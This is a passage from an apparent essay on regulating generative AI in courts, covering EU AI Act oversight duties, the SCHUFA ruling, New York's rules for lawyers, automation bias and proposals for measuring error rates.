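The law is stricter with arbitrators, who may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association, which offers an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes, opposed the bill. The tool was trained on more than 1,500 past decisions and can generate a decision if the parties choose to use it.

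### Suppliers of systems for European courts

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The supplier must also enable that person to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Other articles require the supplier to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and require the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

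High-risk systems include those intended to help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. A tool like JudgeGPT would almost certainly count. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and a supplier might claim this exemption for a tool like the Default Assistant. But when staff have only a few minutes for each file, the tool's preparatory work may largely determine the outcome.

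Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* that lawyers' own research and citizens' requests for legal advice fall outside the high-risk category. Article 14 would therefore not have applied to the chatbot that Steven Schwartz used in *Mata*. Kieslich and colleagues also criticise the EU for leaving risk assessment mainly to the companies, which have an interest in the result.

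These duties were due to apply to court systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. European courts that adopt such systems before then will have to rely on their own rules and on the supplier's voluntary compliance for the protections in Article 14.

### The person whom a score affects

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

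The EU Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise only the lender would have had to explain the score to her, and it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

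The ruling concerned credit, and a separate EU directive governs automated decisions by criminal justice authorities. But the ruling's reasoning would help someone in the position of Eric Loomis, who wanted to challenge a secret formula after a judge had mentioned its score.

The phrase "draws strongly" describes reliance, so it raises the same measurement problem as the experiments. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. When refusal follows a low score less consistently, the rate of agreement would not be enough to establish whether staff draw strongly on the score, as the bail studies showed. An organisation could point to frequent overrides even if its staff overruled the score almost at random.

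### Procedure in place of evidence

James Bryan Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, compared the state's rules with the research on reliance. The duty to understand a tool corresponds to calibration, because a lawyer's confidence should match what the tool can do. Verifying output in proportion to the task corresponds to functional specificity, because the lawyer has to know which tasks the tool does badly. Reviewing a document before signing it corresponds to the reliance decision, in which the lawyer accepts the tool's correct output and rejects its errors.

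To do these things well, she needs to know how often the tool fails at each task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reader is to catch them. Williams argues that nobody has produced this body of evidence for generative AI in law. The institutions that write the rules know that it is missing and repeatedly ask for error rates and independent tests. Meanwhile, they require things they can supply, such as written policies, training, pilot projects and human review. An institution can easily show that it has done these things, but none of them measures how often the tool is wrong, and *Withers* showed that a written policy may achieve little.

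Measuring AI error rates then falls to people who are badly placed to do it. Guidance for New York's legal aid organisations advises them to track their own error rates. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), where a witness had used Copilot to check a financial calculation, the judge tried a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. The variation was a sensible reason for caution, but it did not show how often Copilot is wrong.

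Williams's claim is slightly too broad. Worledge and colleagues measured the Default Assistant's accuracy separately for each legal requirement, and a reviewer with those figures would know where to spend her time. But the assistant answers fixed questions about a limited file, and drafting a brief is much more open-ended. Williams treats document review as the exception because lawyers can measure its error rate by sampling.

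### What review cannot find

The gap in the evidence matters most for omissions. Suppose a lawyer is reviewing a brief that gives the time limit for a claim as three years and cites two real cases in support. If a higher court shortened the limit to two years last spring, the brief could still be worded exactly the same. The lawyer therefore cannot tell whether the limit has changed by checking only the brief and its two cases, no matter how many times she rereads them.

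Williams argues that finding an omission requires redoing the research. He cites a New York judge who said a major problem with AI-generated filings is that they neglect binding appellate decisions.

A reviewer can look outside the text in easier ways, although none is complete. A citator, a database that lists later cases mentioning an earlier one, would reveal the new decision if it referred to either of the old cases. It would probably not help if the new decision relied on a different line of cases. The opposing lawyer may also find the new decision, but one who used the same tool may miss it too, and a defendant who never responds will not find it.

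A research team could estimate how often a tool leaves out binding authority by having experienced lawyers redo the research for a sample of briefs. At six hours each, 50 briefs would take 300 hours. A bar association could do that much work and publish the result, but a lawyer working alone could not. This supports Williams's view that courts and researchers should share the work of testing instead of leaving it to each user.

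### What the duties can still achieve

A court needs to know who is responsible for a document, even if nobody can measure how reliable the tool that wrote it is. The court cannot fine a language model, and a client who loses because of an invented case needs someone to hold responsible. A rule that makes the signer answer for the whole document meets both needs. It can also lead the signer to refuse work she cannot check. Williams lists refusal as one option, along with dividing the task so that the tool does only the parts she can verify.

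This reply justifies holding the signer responsible, but not solely responsible. The supplier knows more than she does about the tool's failures, and a manager decides how many documents she must sign in a day. Article 14 puts some of the burden on the supplier, while the New York and California duties fall on the people who use the tool.

Lawyers can also do much of what the New York model rule requires without knowing the tool's error rate. If a lawyer looks up every citation, she does not need to know whether the tool invents one in 50 or one in 5,000, though she would if she wanted to check only some of them. Software can do some of the checking. Williams describes a 2026 benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in which the systems tested reliably detected cases that did not exist, but not wrong page references or misdescriptions of real cases. The system that found the most errors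 caught 83% of them, but it also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

A more hopeful reply is that duties encourage people to measure how well tools perform. Formal Opinion 512 gives lawyers a reason to test a tool, because good results let them verify less. New York's model rule gives them no such reason, because it requires the same review however good the tool's record is. In document review, parties agreed to test samples of discarded documents and report the results, and measurement became common. Rules on generative AI would probably have a similar effect if they required suppliers or courts to provide error rates, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems, rather than just giving a general instruction to understand the tool.

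### Whether law can regulate automation bias

Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024) argue in *Automation bias in public administration* that the law is wrong to divide decisions into automated and human ones. When an official accepts a system's recommendations without engaging with the case, the decision counts as human in law, but the official adds little to its quality. They warn that excessive reliance on a support system could even make it do more harm than good, and they consider EU and national law inadequate to deal with this.

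In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether Article 14 is right to focus on enabling awareness of automation bias, and whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly. They also object that concentrating on suppliers neglects the setting in which people use the system. For example, a supplier can warn a caseworker about automation bias, but her employer decides how much time she has for each file.

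Explaining the errors to the students in Skitka's study helped them avoid following wrong instructions, but it did not help them notice problems the system had failed to flag. It is therefore worth requiring that reviewers be aware of these errors, as long as legislators do not expect awareness to solve the problem.

A direct ban on automation bias would be hard to enforce, because a single file seldom shows whether an official deferred to the system or made the same mistake independently. A law could instead require employers to test staff on files containing known errors and to give them enough time to check each file. Such a law would regulate the conditions that encourage automation bias and the harm that results, and no one would have to prove what an official was thinking.

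### Training, deciding first and independent testing

Training is the cheapest proposal, and New York already requires it. The Pakistani trial suggests that practice with a particular tool can change how judges use it. A general talk on AI had much less effect. But instructors can teach staff where a tool fails only after someone has found out. Until then, they can teach the general risks and show examples, but cannot tell staff how closely to check the tool's output on a given task.

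A rule could instead require officials to record their own answer before they see the system's. The experiments on deciding first gave mixed results, so the case for such a rule rests partly on the records it would create, which would show how often a score changed an official's mind. That is close to what a court applying the SCHUFA ruling needs to know. The procedure suits bail recommendations and yes-or-no checks of court papers, but it makes little sense for drafting, because a judge who had already written her own judgment would have no use for the system's draft.

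The New York committee's subgroup on bias has suggested a structured review whenever a person overrides an AI recommendation. This would catch some bad overrides, but it would miss every case where someone accepted wrong advice, and the extra work could discourage staff from disagreeing. Also reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations would address both problems.

Independent testing would fill a gap in the other proposals. Williams proposes shared tests for each legal task, and software that lets a court or law firm run the same tests on its own confidential documents. Testing on those documents matters because a tool that handles clean text well may fail on a 500-page scanned record. Experts often disagree about the right answer to a legal question, so the tests would work best for narrower matters, such as whether a quotation is accurate or a summary includes every date. Testing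 the tool alone would also not measure how many of its errors the staff would catch.

New York could start by adding a measured error rate for each task to its list of approved products, alongside the technology division's judgement about security. The courts keep the prompts that judges and staff enter, which could be used to build realistic tests. The division would have to repeat the tests because suppliers change their models, sometimes without changing the name, and because an unchanged tool becomes less accurate when the law changes. But it already expects to update the list regularly as new products appear.
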